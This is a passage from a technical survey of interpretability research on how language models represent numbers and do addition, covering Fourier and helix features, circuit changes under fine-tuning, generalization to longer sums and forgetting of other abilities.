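One experiment tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by running it on a sum with a different first operand and replacing that operand's vector with the one the fitted formula gives for the intended operand, *a*. In the layer where the replacement worked best, it raised the logit of the intended answer by 7.21. The model's actual vector for *a* raised it by 8.34, and a fit without the straight line raised it by 6.83. Keeping the nine directions in which the vectors vary most gave 6.13, and a polynomial in *a*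 gave 3.09. The helix preserved about 86% of the effect of the real vector with nine numbers.

The fit also worked well for subtracting 23 and for deciding whether a number is even, but it did worse than the nine general directions on dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0. Models may therefore also represent numbers in ways that addition does not need.

Kantamneni and Tegmark traced three stages of addition in GPT-J. A few heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices of both operands to the last token. There, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into the helix of the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 convert it into logits. Twenty of the 448 heads accounted for 83.9% of the effect of all heads. Of these, eleven mainly moved the operands, five wrote the sum to the logits and four did some of both. About 1% of GPT-J's neurons were enough for 80% of the prompts. When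 they replaced the inputs of these neurons with values from fitted waves, the model kept about three quarters of its performance.

They did not find the step in which the two operand helices become one. In theory, an MLP could use the identity

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

On the clock with ten marks, 5 is at 180° and 3 is at 108°. Combining their cosines and sines gives (−1) × (−0.31) − 0 × 0.95 = 0.31, which is the cosine of 288°, the position of 8. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that GPT-J does something like this but could not isolate the calculation. The helix of the sum also explained less in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other two models. They attribute this to Llama's different type of MLP and say the Clock algorithm may be only one of several methods.

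The helix extends the Fourier account. Its short periods correspond to Zhou and colleagues' classification, and the line and the period of 100 provide the approximation. The two studies disagree more about where the calculation happens. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that MLPs mostly produce the sum and that most of the important attention heads carry operands, which agrees with the transport explanation of the attention results in GPT-2-XL. The same kinds of feature appear in a fine-tuned model and in three models without fine-tuning, so fine-tuning on sums is not necessary for them. But these are different models, so this is not a comparison of one model before and after fine-tuning.

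### When the features form in pretraining

A peak in the spectrum does not guarantee that a model can use the pattern. In *Convergent Evolution*, a later study from largely the same team, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in training text. Round numbers are common in writing, and that alone produces a periodic signal. The paper therefore criticises inferring modular structure from spectra and names the 2024 study as an example.

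Their argument rests on a simple construction. Suppose an embedding has a single entry and places each number n from 0 to 999 at

e(n) = 5 × (last digit of n) + B × (n without its last digit)

With B = 0.03, the number 42 is at 10.12, 52 is at 10.15 and 43 is at 15.12. Numbers with the same last digit lie close together, and a few cut-off points separate all ten groups. With B = 31, they are at 134, 165 and 139, so 43 lies between 42 and 52, and numbers with different last digits are mixed along the whole line. A linear classifier, which weights the entries and adds them up, can then find the last digit only about 10.9% of the time, barely better than guessing, even though the wave with period 10 has the same height in both cases.

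Fu and colleagues therefore trained linear classifiers to predict a number's remainder from its embedding. On a scale where 0 means guessing and 100 means perfect prediction, the classifiers for division by 10 scored 99.9 on GPT-2-small's embeddings and 99.4 on GPT-2-XL's. The criticism thus does not refute Zhou and colleagues' explanation, since the embeddings in their experiments contain usable last digits as well as a visible peak. For division by 7, the classifiers performed at chance on both models.

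To find out what the features depend on, Fu and colleagues pretrained models with about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of educational web text. In some runs they altered the text or limited how much of it the model could use at once. The table gives the scores for remainders after division by 10.

| Change during pretraining | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers visible at a time | 77.2 |
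| At most 64 tokens visible at a time | 72.0 |
| Only one number visible at a time | 45.0 |
| Only 2 tokens visible at a time | 40.6 |
| Numbers taken from other documents, in their original order | 28.8 |
| Each number replaced by a random one, with the same overall frequencies | About 0 |

All seven models had the same peaks in their spectra. The usable features depended on the link between numbers and the surrounding words, and on numbers appearing together. In the unaltered run, both the peaks and the scores rose smoothly from the beginning of pretraining. A well-trained model should therefore already have these features before fine-tuning.

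Fu and colleagues also fine-tuned the unaltered model and the one that had seen only random numbers on six- and nine-digit addition. The unaltered model learned much faster on both. This extends the transplant result to numbers with several tokens, but the comparison has a similar weakness. The other model has also not learned how numbers relate to text, so the missing remainders may not be the only cause of its slower learning.

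### Multi-token sums can create the features too

Models trained on addition from scratch sometimes develop Fourier features. When Fu and colleagues trained such models on additions of up to nine digits, the embeddings acquired periods 2, 5 and 10, and remainder accuracy was nearly perfect. With sums up to 999, where every number is a single token, the outcome depended on the optimizer and the random seed, and remainder accuracy stayed near chance. This second result is consistent with GPT-2-XL, which did not develop the features when trained from scratch on single-token sums.

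The difference comes from how a long sum splits into tokens. A tokenizer that groups digits in threes turns 123,456 + 654,987 into two smaller sums. The last tokens give 456 + 987 = 1,443, so the model writes 443 and carries 1. The first tokens give 123 + 654 + 1 = 778. To write 443, the model has to find the remainder of 1,443 after division by 1,000, and waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 repeat a whole number of times in 1,000. A sum that fits in one token never wraps around in this way, so single-token addition does not favour these periods.

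Changing the number base was a harder test of the same explanation. Models trained on six-digit sums in base 15 learned remainders for 3, 5 and 15 instead of 2, 5 and 10, while in base 16 they learned no usable remainders. Fu and colleagues argue that base 16 is at a disadvantage because 16, unlike 10 and 15, has no factors that would split the problem into smaller independent ones.

The training method can also matter. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) compares two models trained to multiply, one in the ordinary way and one with an implicit chain of thought, a method that starts with written intermediate steps and gradually removes them. In the final layer of the second model, the ten digits lie on the corners of a pentagonal prism, with the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on the other. The position around a pentagon corresponds to a wave with period 5,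 and the choice between pentagons corresponds to a wave with period 2. The ordinarily trained model has no obvious such pattern.

A model can therefore acquire these wave features through either pretraining or sufficiently demanding arithmetic training. For long numbers, finding them in a fine-tuned model does not prove that they came from pretraining without measurements of the same model before and after fine-tuning.

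### What fine-tuning does to existing waves

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) makes such a measurement on calendar months rather than ordinary sums. It builds on *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which found that Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about months with the same base-10 addition it uses for numbers. To find the month four months after November, the model would first compute 11 + 4 = 15 and then convert this to March. A group of 28 neurons in layer 18 calculates the sum using Fourier features.

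The later study trained linear probes to read the sine and cosine of the sum from the last token's vector, before and after fine-tuning with LoRA. It measured the fit by R², which is 1 when the probe's readings match the ideal wave and 0 when they do no better than a constant. In layer 18, R² rose by an average of 0.23 for the periods 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50, compared with about 0.04 for other periods. The circles also looked sharper. Fine-tuning seems to have strengthened the periods the model already used, which the study proposes as a possible reason for the gain in performance.

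The probes cannot confirm that the sharper circles cause the better answers, because a model that gets more sums right will usually represent their results more clearly, whatever the reason for its improvement. One could test this by returning the circles to their original shape in the fine-tuned model and checking whether its accuracy falls. The fall might be only partial. When *Arithmetic in the Wild* tried to change the model's answers by moving its vectors along the Fourier features in layer 18, it had to scale the change by a factor of 10, and it suggests that these features alone may not fully override later calculations.

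A small experiment shows that changing number embeddings can affect arithmetic accuracy. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) trained a probe that assumes embeddings represent numbers as waves. In most of the models they studied, it could recover the value of almost any number from its embedding. In Llama 3 1B, it failed on only four numbers, 0, 4, 977 and 999. They froze the probe and adjusted these four embeddings until it could read them. The error rate on problems involving the four numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0% for addition and from 8.5% to 7.7% for multiplication.

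The adjustment did not fix most of the errors, so faulty embeddings explain only part of them. The share of addition errors involving a number the probe could not read ranged from 1% in Llama 3 3B to 41% in OLMo 2 13B. OLMo 2 32B's embeddings barely resembled waves, yet the model got only 0.05% of additions wrong. It may use another representation, or it may form the waves in its first layers, just as GPT-J's helix becomes much clearer after layer 0.

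Apart from such exceptions, the features are similar enough across models that comparing them before and after tuning is practical. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compared the embeddings of eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families and found that all had the same 63 strongest frequencies. The paper also probed numbers inside ordinary sentences about topics such as medicine and cooking. Probes trained on one middle layer worked on most of the others, so a researcher could use one probe to follow a number through a model and its fine-tuned version. Probes trained only on bare mathematical prompts worked poorly on ordinary sentences, so a study that fine-tunes on word problems would need to train its probes on natural text.

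### Building the features in

A developer could also supply Fourier features directly instead of relying on pretraining to produce them. *FoNE* (Fourier Number Embedding; Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2025) turns every number into a single token and computes its embedding from a formula. For each digit, the embedding contains the cosine and sine of the number's angle on a clock, with 10 marks for the ones digit, 100 for the tens digit, 1,000 for the hundreds digit and so on. The number 42 has the angles 72° and 151.2°, which give the four entries 0.31, 0.95, −0.88 and 0.48. Zeros fill the remaining entries, and the model adds the result to the embedding of a general number token.

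For each digit of the answer, the model produces a pair of values and picks the closest of ten positions around a circle, one for each digit from 0 to 9. For 76, one pair should point to 6 and the other to 7. This lets the model output an entire number in one step, without a separate logit for every possible number.

Zhou and colleagues trained models from random initial parameters on arithmetic alone. On additions of six-digit decimal numbers, a model with 38 million parameters reached 99% accuracy after 6,400 training examples. Models with ordinary number tokens needed 409,600 examples, 64 times as many. With 3,200 examples, the small model already did better than a pretrained Llama-3.2-1B fine-tuned on the same task. Their method was also the only one in the comparison that correctly solved all of the more than 100,000 test problems in addition, subtraction and multiplication.

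This is further evidence that the representation of numbers limits how well a model learns sums. It is less clear how much the Fourier features themselves contribute. FoNE also shortens each number to one token and trains the model to predict each digit of the answer separately from ten options, and either change could make the task easier without any Fourier features. Testing a version with the same tokens and digit-by-digit output, but with a random vector for each number, would separate the effect of the Fourier features from that of the other changes.

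The results also give little evidence about adding such embeddings to a model that is already pretrained. The heads and MLPs of Llama-3.2-1B have learned to use its existing vectors for 42 and 34, and would have to adapt to new ones. It is also disputed whether FoNE suits general language models. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) sets out requirements for encoding a number as one token and argues that FoNE does not meet them.

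## New algorithm or strengthened old one

A model can keep its pretrained number vectors during fine-tuning and still change how it combines them. To decide whether an arithmetic-tuned model runs a new algorithm or a stronger version of the old one, researchers have to compare it with its pretrained version at three levels, and their conclusions can differ between levels.

### Three levels of sameness

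- The components are the same if the heads and MLPs that matter for sums before training also matter afterwards.
- The roles and representations are the same if each component still does its old job and writes its result in a form that the other components can read. For example, a head that copied the second operand to the last token still copies it.
- The input-output rule is the same if both models would answer every sum alike, including sums that nobody has tried. Fine-tuning is supposed to correct mistakes, so the rule always changes a little. The useful question is whether the tuned model does the same kinds of sum more reliably or has a procedure that reaches further.

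Finding the same components before and after fine-tuning does not show that they play the same roles. For example, a late MLP that supplied ranges of results in the pretrained model could start computing carries after fine-tuning, and the two lists of components would still be identical.

A model's answers can also change while its components keep the same roles. In the toy example with the sum 42 + 34, the three heuristic neurons add 9 to the logit of 76 and 6 to that of 66. Suppose an unrelated component adds 4 to the logit of 66, so that the model answers 66. If fine-tuning doubles the output of the three neurons, 76 gets 18 and 66 gets 12 + 4 = 16, so the model answers 76, the correct sum, using the old algorithm.

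Two models can also give identical answers using different mechanisms. One could add column by column while the other combines heuristics, and both could get all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 right.

The table lists a test for each level.

| Level | Test | Result that favours strengthening | What the result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | Find the circuit before and after training, using sums that both models solve | The same heads and MLPs matter, with larger effects | Whether they still do the same job |
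| Roles and representations | Copy a component's output from the tuned model into the pretrained one, on the same sum | The pretrained model gets more sums right | Whether other components have taken on new jobs |
| Input-output rule | Test numbers outside the trained range and compare the errors | Accuracy drops near the edge of the range, and sums solved before stay solved | A new algorithm might also work only within the trained range |

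### Wrappers around old abilities

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied small transformers whose abilities they knew in advance. They built some with Tracr, a library that turns a program into transformer weights, and trained others on strings generated by a formal grammar. They say a model has a capability if a linear readout from some layer gives the correct result for every input in a stated domain. The domain has to be stated because a system may be able to do a task only within limits. For example, an 8-bit adder can add, but it turns 200 + 100 into 44 because it cannot represent numbers above 255.

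In their main experiment, Jain and colleagues took a model that had learned to count how often the letter a occurs in a string and fine-tuned it for 10,000 steps to count the letter b. In some or all of the fine-tuning strings, b occurred exactly once more than a, so the model could get those strings right either by learning to count b or by still counting a and adding one. They call such a small addition to an existing capability a wrapper. A string with five a's and two b's distinguishes the two solutions, since the wrapper gives 6 and counting b gives 2.

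When b made up just 0.1% of the counting examples in pretraining, the fine-tuned model usually did well only on strings where the shortcut worked. When b had been common in pretraining, the model learned to count it properly, as long as the shortcut sometimes failed during fine-tuning.

Three tests showed that the old capability survived under the wrapper:

- Pruning: after fine-tuning with a low learning rate, removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored the model's ability to count a and damaged its ability to count b.
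- Probing: a linear probe could still read the number of a's from the residual stream in most settings. Its accuracy dropped only when the learning rate was higher and the model had relied on the shortcut.
- Reverse fine-tuning: Jain and colleagues trained the model to count a again. It took 100 to 1,000 steps when b had been common in pretraining and about 3,000 when b had been rare. A control model that had learned only to count b in pretraining needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate.

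They repeated the probing and the reverse fine-tuning on models that write children's stories and had been fine-tuned to avoid plot twists. After one version of this training, 12% of the stories still had a twist. Thirty steps of reverse fine-tuning raised this to 56%, compared with 31% for a control model that had never seen twists in pretraining and also started at 12%. Nearly all the published percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests 16 stories per figure, so the comparison is probably nine stories against five. The loss curves are better evidence, since loss also fell much faster for the fine-tuned models than for the controls.

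Fine-tuning sometimes changed the underlying computation. With a higher learning rate and no shortcut in the data, a Tracr model shifted its attention away from the letter a. Jain and colleagues themselves added the shortcut to the data, so their experiments show what a model does when it can solve a task by slightly modifying an old ability. Such a modification may be available for some arithmetic. Llama-7B handles negative results badly, and it could learn 3 − 5 = −2 by computing 5 − 3 as before and writing a minus sign in front. It is less obvious what the equivalent modification would be for 42 + 34.

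### Entity tracking in arithmetic-tuned LLaMA

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) compared full-sized language models before and after fine-tuning. Prakash was also the first author of the later paper Constructive Circuit Amplification. The task was entity tracking, or keeping track of which object belongs where. The model reads seven statements such as "The apple is in Box F" and completes "Box F contains the". Guessing among the seven objects would be right 14% of the time.

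The researchers used LLaMA-7B and three fine-tuned versions of it. Vicuna was fine-tuned on conversations, Goat on arithmetic with LoRA, and FLoat on the same arithmetic with every parameter trainable. Using path patching, they found a circuit of 72 attention heads in the original LLaMA-7B. They then ran each model with the output of every head outside this circuit replaced by its average, keeping all the MLPs. The table gives accuracy in percent.

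| Model | Further training | Whole model | LLaMA's 72 heads only | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | None | 66 | 66 | 100 |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67 | 65 | 97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, LoRA | 82 | 73 | 89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all parameters | 82 | 72 | 88 |

Random circuits of the same size scored 0 or 1%, so the 72 heads matter in all four models. In Goat, they score higher than the full original LLaMA-7B.

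To see what the heads do, Prakash and colleagues copied their outputs from one prompt to another. In a simplified example with three boxes, the first prompt asks what is in the third box listed. The second asks about its first box, which contains a document, and its third box contains a cross. When they copied the outputs of certain heads from the first prompt into the second, the model answered "cross". These heads therefore carry the position of the right object in the list, not its name or the letter on the box. Other heads use this position to fetch the object. The same groups of heads did the same jobs in all four models, although the fetching heads were more accurate after fine-tuning.

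Prakash and colleagues then introduced cross-model activation patching, which replaces a component's output in one model with the same component's output from another model on the same prompt. Copying the fetching heads' outputs from Goat or FLoat into LLaMA-7B raised its accuracy to the level of the tuned models. Copying the outputs of the heads that pass on the position also helped. This is the strongest evidence in the study, because LLaMA-7B could not have used these outputs if fine-tuning had changed how they represent objects and positions.

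The argument that the fine-tuned models use the same circuit is weaker. The original 72 heads have a faithfulness of 89% in Goat, but most of that accuracy was there before fine-tuning. Goat's accuracy rose 16 points, from 66% to 82%, and the original heads account for 7 of those points, while the other 9 require more heads. When Prakash and colleagues searched for the circuit again in Goat and FLoat, they found 175 heads in each, including nearly all of the original 72. The added heads have the same roles as the original ones, so fine-tuning enlarged the circuit without giving it a new method.

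The study also provides no direct evidence about addition. It examined a skill that Goat's training did not target, and it did not study the heads and neurons that compute sums such as 42 + 34. Prakash and colleagues caution that one task and three tuned models cannot show whether fine-tuning usually preserves mechanisms.

### Strengthening and reversal

*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili, 2025) follows a well-studied circuit through much longer training. GPT-2 small completes "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to" with "Rebecca" because certain attention heads copy the name that occurs only once. Before fine-tuning, the logit of the correct name was on average 3.55 higher than that of the repeated name, making the correct name about 35 times as probable. Fine-tuning on such sentences raised the difference to 11.56 after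 three epochs and 26.83 after a hundred.

Chhabra and colleagues found three sources of the increase. The old heads performed their functions more strongly, new heads began to perform the same functions, and some backup heads, which normally take over only when the main copying heads fail, became copying heads. The direct effect of one backup head (head 10 in layer 10) on the answer rose from 0.4 to 1.8. Most of the increase came from the old circuit. Components outside it contributed 2.2 of the new circuit's difference of 11.50 after three epochs, and 0.41 of 26.65 after a hundred.

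They also trained the model on wrong completions. With sentences such as "Mark gave flowers to Mark", the average difference fell from 3.55 to −11.06 within five epochs. The model learned the opposite rule by reusing the same components, without building a separate mechanism for the wrong answer. The copying heads now favoured the repeated name, and heads that had worked against the right name now worked against the repeated one. Finding familiar heads in a fine-tuned model therefore does not prove that it still computes what it used to.

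Chhabra and colleagues then retrained the corrupted models on correct sentences. The heads regained their original functions within a few epochs, and some of those functions were stronger than before. A second circuit, which compares numbers to find the greater one, behaved the same way under training, corruption and retraining. The evidence covers one small model and two tasks that the model could already do before fine-tuning.

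### When the model starts out poor

Wang and colleagues object to all of these studies for this last reason. GPT-2 gets about 98% of the sentences with names right before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning can do little except make the existing mechanism's answers more confident. They also point out that Prakash and colleagues' models had trained on general data, not on the task itself. Wang and colleagues' own models started with low accuracy on sums, and they conclude that rewiring appears when a model has to learn a task it does badly.

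The objection applies well to Chhabra and colleagues' study. It applies less well to Jain and colleagues' study, where models that could barely count b when it was rare in pretraining still ended up with a wrapper instead of a new counting mechanism. LLaMA-7B's 66% on entity tracking also left room for substantial improvement. In arithmetic, too, a poor start does not always lead to new parts. Pythia 2.8B solved only 0.9% of Stolfo and colleagues' three-number questions before fine-tuning, and afterward it used the late MLPs that already handled two-number sums.

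The two sides also compared different parts of the circuits. Prakash and colleagues compared sets of heads, as did Chhabra and colleagues for the most part. Wang and colleagues also found that heads and MLPs stay similar, but they disagree with the other two groups because of what they found in the edges. If Prakash and colleagues had counted edges with a fixed cut-off in LLaMA-7B and Goat, they might have reported rewiring too.

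Evidence from training on worked mathematical solutions is also mixed. *Thinking Sparks!* mapped the circuits of Qwen models every 100 steps during such training and found many new heads in the middle and later layers, most of which stayed in the circuit. During reinforcement learning with GRPO, the number of new heads rose and fell with the reward. *The Readout Shortcut* (2026) finds that small models often produce a final answer by copying a number from the written steps. Pretrained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models already did this. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, raised Gemma's copying score from 0.34 to 0.54 but did not create the mechanism. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) lists several other comparisons, most of which report reuse. One found that DPO bypasses a pretrained ability without removing it, much like a wrapper.

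### Does rewiring make a new algorithm?

Whether rewiring the same heads and MLPs creates a new algorithm depends on what information the new connections carry. Suppose that a late MLP gains one new input during training, and that the model has to compute 58 + 34. If the input is another copy of 58 from an attention head, the MLP gets a cleaner version of information it already had, and the steps of the calculation stay the same. If the input is the carry from 8 + 4, sent by an earlier MLP, the late MLP can add 1 to the tens, a step that the pretrained model may never have performed. Counting edges does not distinguish these cases, because each adds one edge.

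The algorithm can reasonably be called new if the tuned model relies on an intermediate quantity that the pretrained model did not use. Researchers can test this by changing only that quantity in both models. For example, if only the tuned model uses the carry in 58 + 34, removing it should change that model's answer from 92 to 82 and have no such effect in the pretrained model. The closest published experiment is Dalton's attempt to change the carry in Olmo-3, but it compared later stages of training with each other, not with the pretrained model, and the changes usually failed to produce the predicted answer.

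By this criterion, the edge changes measured in Pythia-1.4B don't show whether fine-tuning creates a new algorithm or strengthens an old one. Yu and Ananiadou's pruning experiment in Llama-7B is better evidence for strengthening, because about 5% of the late neurons, all present before fine-tuning, were enough for most of the gain. The experiment doesn't show whether those neurons received a new kind of input from the trained layer.

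### Sums outside the trained range

Behavioural tests can rule out some explanations, but they cannot reveal the mechanism. The most common test holds back some pairs of numbers from training. Pythia-1.4B did well on such sums after fine-tuning, which rules out plain memorisation. A random split is fairly lenient, though, because 34 + 42 may be in the training set when 42 + 34 is in the test set. A stricter test would withhold both orders and whole blocks, such as every sum of a number in the forties and one in the thirties. Even that would not rule out heuristics, because a neuron that promotes results around 76 can learn from 51 + 25.

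Numbers longer than those in training are a harder test. Barman, Naim and Asher (*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, 2026) fully fine-tuned pretrained models on 50,000 additions each and tested them on numbers with one to four extra digits. Rivadeneira Quintero (*Don't Train It, Write It*, 2026) trained two Qwen2.5 models with LoRA on 25,600 additions of up to 12 digits and tested them on up to 30. The table gives the percentage of completely correct answers. For the first four models, "slightly longer" means one or two extra digits and "much longer" means three or four. For the last two, "slightly longer" means 13 to 20 digits in total and "much longer" means 21 to 30.

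| Model | Training | Most digits in training | Trained lengths | Slightly longer | Much longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M | Full | 6 | 94.7 | 15.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Full | 15 | 94.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Full | 20 | 76.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Lucie-7B | Full | 30 | 98.6 | 13.6 | 2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | LoRA | 12 | 91.5 | 13.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | LoRA | 12 | 81.5 | 18.0 | 0.0 |

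None of these models learned addition in general, though a little ability carries over to longer sums. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-0.5B solved at most 2% of sums at any length from nine digits up, so its 18% on 13 to 20 digits must come from the fine-tuning. But in every model, accuracy is near zero on sums a few digits longer.

The models could have replaced their old heuristics and still collapsed. A column method that finds matching digits by their place in the prompt would fail when the digits appeared in unfamiliar places. Some results support this explanation. Barman and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6B an additional signal for each digit's column, a technique called Abacus. Its accuracy rose from 0 to 72.9% on numbers that were slightly too long and from 0 to 34.2% on longer ones. The signal marks which digits belong together but contains no rule for adding or carrying, so much of the original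 failure probably came from misaligning the digits.

Better number features helped less with longer numbers. In the fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a linear probe at the answer position read the last digit of the first number with 87.0% accuracy and that of the second with 98.1%, but it read the last digit of the sum with only 12.7% accuracy, near the 10% expected from guessing. The model usually writes that digit correctly, so it must compute it elsewhere or in a form that a linear probe misses. Adding Fourier-style features and training the model to represent carries raised the probe's accuracy on the sum's last digit to 84.8%. The model's accuracy on slightly longer numbers rose from 0.1% to 26.7%, but on even longer numbers it was still only 0.1%.

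The tasks a model trains on alongside addition also affect how well it handles number lengths it has not practised. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) trained the pretrained SmolLM-360M on an arithmetic task with short numbers and on a related task with longer ones. The model then solved the first task at lengths it had not practised. Replacing the related task with copying the first number removed the benefit.

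Rivadeneira Quintero's main experiment shows that a model of this size can add long numbers. An AI agent wrote additional heads and neurons for column addition directly into the weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B, without training it. The agent could run the model only on numbers of up to 12 digits, but all five versions for this model, and five more for Qwen2.5-0.5B, were exact on every test sum up to 30 digits. These versions read the digits through the original model's embeddings and position signals, so those contain enough information to line up 30-digit numbers. Some of the added parts calculate with higher numerical precision than the rest of the model, so ordinary training might not find the same solution.

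These hand-built versions also illustrate the limits of testing. Barman and colleagues adapt an argument by the philosopher Saul Kripke, in which someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic objects that their past sums don't make 125 the right answer, because those sums fit both ordinary addition and "quus", a made-up rule that gives the normal sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. So no finite set of correct sums can show which rule a model follows.

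Each of the ten versions scored 100% on 3,000 test sums, but none follows the rule of addition everywhere. The agent reported that a long enough carry can make them fail. In 123,456,789 + 876,543,211, the units produce a carry and the digits in each of the other eight columns add up to 9, so the carry has to pass through every column to give 1,000,000,000. The versions may fail after five to eight such columns in a row. Knowing how the components work revealed this problem. The random test was unlikely to catch it, because any particular five adjacent columns all add up to 9 in only about one in 100,000 random sums.

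### Errors and further training

Comparing a model's mistakes before and after training can help show whether it learned a new algorithm or strengthened its old one, which accuracy alone cannot. On sums up to 500, Pythia-1.4B's accuracy rose from 9.9% to 63.6%, or from 99 to 636 correct per 1,000 sums. If a new procedure had replaced the old one, and the sums it got right were unrelated to those the old one got right, it would get about 36 of the original 99 wrong. If training had strengthened the old procedure, the model should get far fewer of them wrong. The comparison has to use sums of similar size, because almost any procedure does better on small numbers. Identical wrong answers before and after training would also suggest that the old mechanism still produces them.

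Training on worked solutions can fail this kind of test. In *Thinking Sparks!*, models trained that way often replaced short calculations with long detours and failed problems they had previously solved. That looks more like a new approach than a strengthened old one, although it concerns how a model chooses a method for a whole problem, not how it adds two numbers.

The order in which a model learns digits is better evidence about the task than about what the model kept from pretraining. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) fine-tuned Pythia-1B to add four numbers, which it could not do at all beforehand. The model learned the most significant digit of the answer first, whereas column addition starts with the units because the tens depend on their carry. Learning a rough estimate and then refining it is closer to what range heuristics would produce, but models trained from scratch learned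 the digits in the same order.

Reverse fine-tuning could also test arithmetic models. Goat, for example, solved fewer of Stolfo and colleagues' divisions than the original LLaMA 7B did. Researchers could train Goat briefly on divisions in that format, then train both models for the same length of time on an operation that neither can do. If Goat recovered its division score much faster than it learned the new operation, the old mechanism for division was probably still there. This would not show that Goat uses old mechanisms for the sums it learned in fine-tuning. To test that, researchers would have to disable in Goat the attention heads that are most important for addition in LLaMA, and check whether the newly learned sums fail along with the old ones.

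## What other abilities lose

Fine-tuning on arithmetic changes weights that the model also uses for other tasks, so it can lower scores on grammar, general knowledge and even other kinds of mathematics. Researchers call the loss of earlier abilities through training on a new task catastrophic forgetting. Some apparent forgetting is only a change in how the model writes its answers.

### Measuring the damage

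To measure how much other abilities decline, researchers run the same tests before and after fine-tuning, with the same prompts and scoring program. For a model trained on arithmetic, a sensible set of tests would include other mathematics, multiple-choice knowledge questions, tasks in which the model writes the whole answer, such as programming, and perplexity on ordinary text.

An average over such tests can hide a total loss on some of them. *HyperRepair* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used LoRA to train Qwen2.5-7B to sort requests to a voice assistant into seven types, using 4,000 examples, and then ran 15 general tests. Twelve offer fixed answer options. In the other three, the model writes solutions to competition mathematics problems (MATH) or programs (HumanEval and MBPP). The table gives scores out of 100, with averages computed from the published scores.

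| Test | Before | After LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 tests with fixed options | 65.8 | 57.6 |
| MATH | 39.3 | 0.0 |
| HumanEval | 56.1 | 1.8 |
| MBPP | 63.8 | 0.0 |
| Average of all 15 | 63.3 | 46.2 |

The model lost nearly all its ability to produce mathematical solutions and programs, and about 8 points on the rest. The overall average doesn't distinguish this from a moderate decline in every ability. The training task was unrelated to arithmetic, but the same thing could happen to a model trained to answer sums with a single number.

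The average score on a single test can also mislead, because newly wrong answers cancel out newly right ones. Researchers can avoid this by comparing the model's answers to each problem before and after fine-tuning. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis by Design*, fully fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B on 39,000 problems they generated from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH. Accuracy rose from 67.6% to 78.0% on GSM8K but fell from 46.2% to 39.7% on MATH. They report that the model answered 2.5% of GSM8K problems and 9.1% of MATH problems correctly before fine-tuning but incorrectly after.

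Those percentages must be shares of all test problems, not of the problems the model had solved. Losing 9.1% of the solved MATH problems would lower accuracy by only 4.2 points, but it fell by 6.5. With this definition, the approximate number of problems in each group can be calculated from the scores.

| | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in the test | 1,319 | 5,000 |
| Right before training | 891 | 2,310 |
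| Right before, wrong after | 33 | 455 |
| Wrong before, right after | 171 | 130 |
| Right after training | 1,029 | 1,985 |

After fine-tuning, the model failed about 20% of the MATH problems it had solved before. It also failed about 4% (33) of the GSM8K problems it had solved before, even though its average GSM8K score rose.

Xu and colleagues argue that forgetting caused the fall on MATH, partly because the share of lost problems (9.1%) is larger than the net fall (6.5 points). But the share of lost problems would be larger whatever the cause, because the net fall is the number of lost problems minus the number gained.

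Some answers would also flip between right and wrong without any forgetting, because a model that only just solves a problem may fail it after a tiny change to its weights. A useful control would be to fine-tune the same model twice with different random seeds and count the problems on which the two versions disagree. Random flips alone are unlikely to explain the MATH result, since more than three times as many answers went from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

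### Lost knowledge or a different way of answering

A fine-tuned model may fail a question because it has lost the relevant knowledge, or because its new way of answering uses that knowledge poorly. Xu and colleagues favour the second explanation for MATH. In their comparison of answers to one question, the pretrained model wrote more and drew on background knowledge, while the fine-tuned model kept to the immediate problem. They suggest that training suppressed the retrieval of mathematical facts. A shorter answer also leaves the model fewer written steps to build on.

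One question is weak evidence, but Qwen-2-7B's other results are consistent with this explanation. Xu and colleagues also trained it on five earlier sets of mathematical problems, each cut to the same size. Its MATH score fell by 5.4 to 22.3 points with all six training sets, even their own, which included thousands of problems made from MATH. Practising mathematics is unlikely to make a model forget how to do it, but it could easily teach the model a less effective way of writing solutions.

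Changes in answer format can be even more drastic. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Mathematical Reasoning Finetuning through Mixed Training*, Reynolds (2025) fine-tuned Flan-T5-Base, a 250-million-parameter model, on equations such as "Solve 24 = 1601c − 1605c for c," then tested it on MNLI, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Accuracy fell from 81.0% to 16.5%, and was already below 40% after 1,000 training steps. Guessing among the three labels would score about 33%, so the model probably often wrote something other than a label, such as a number.

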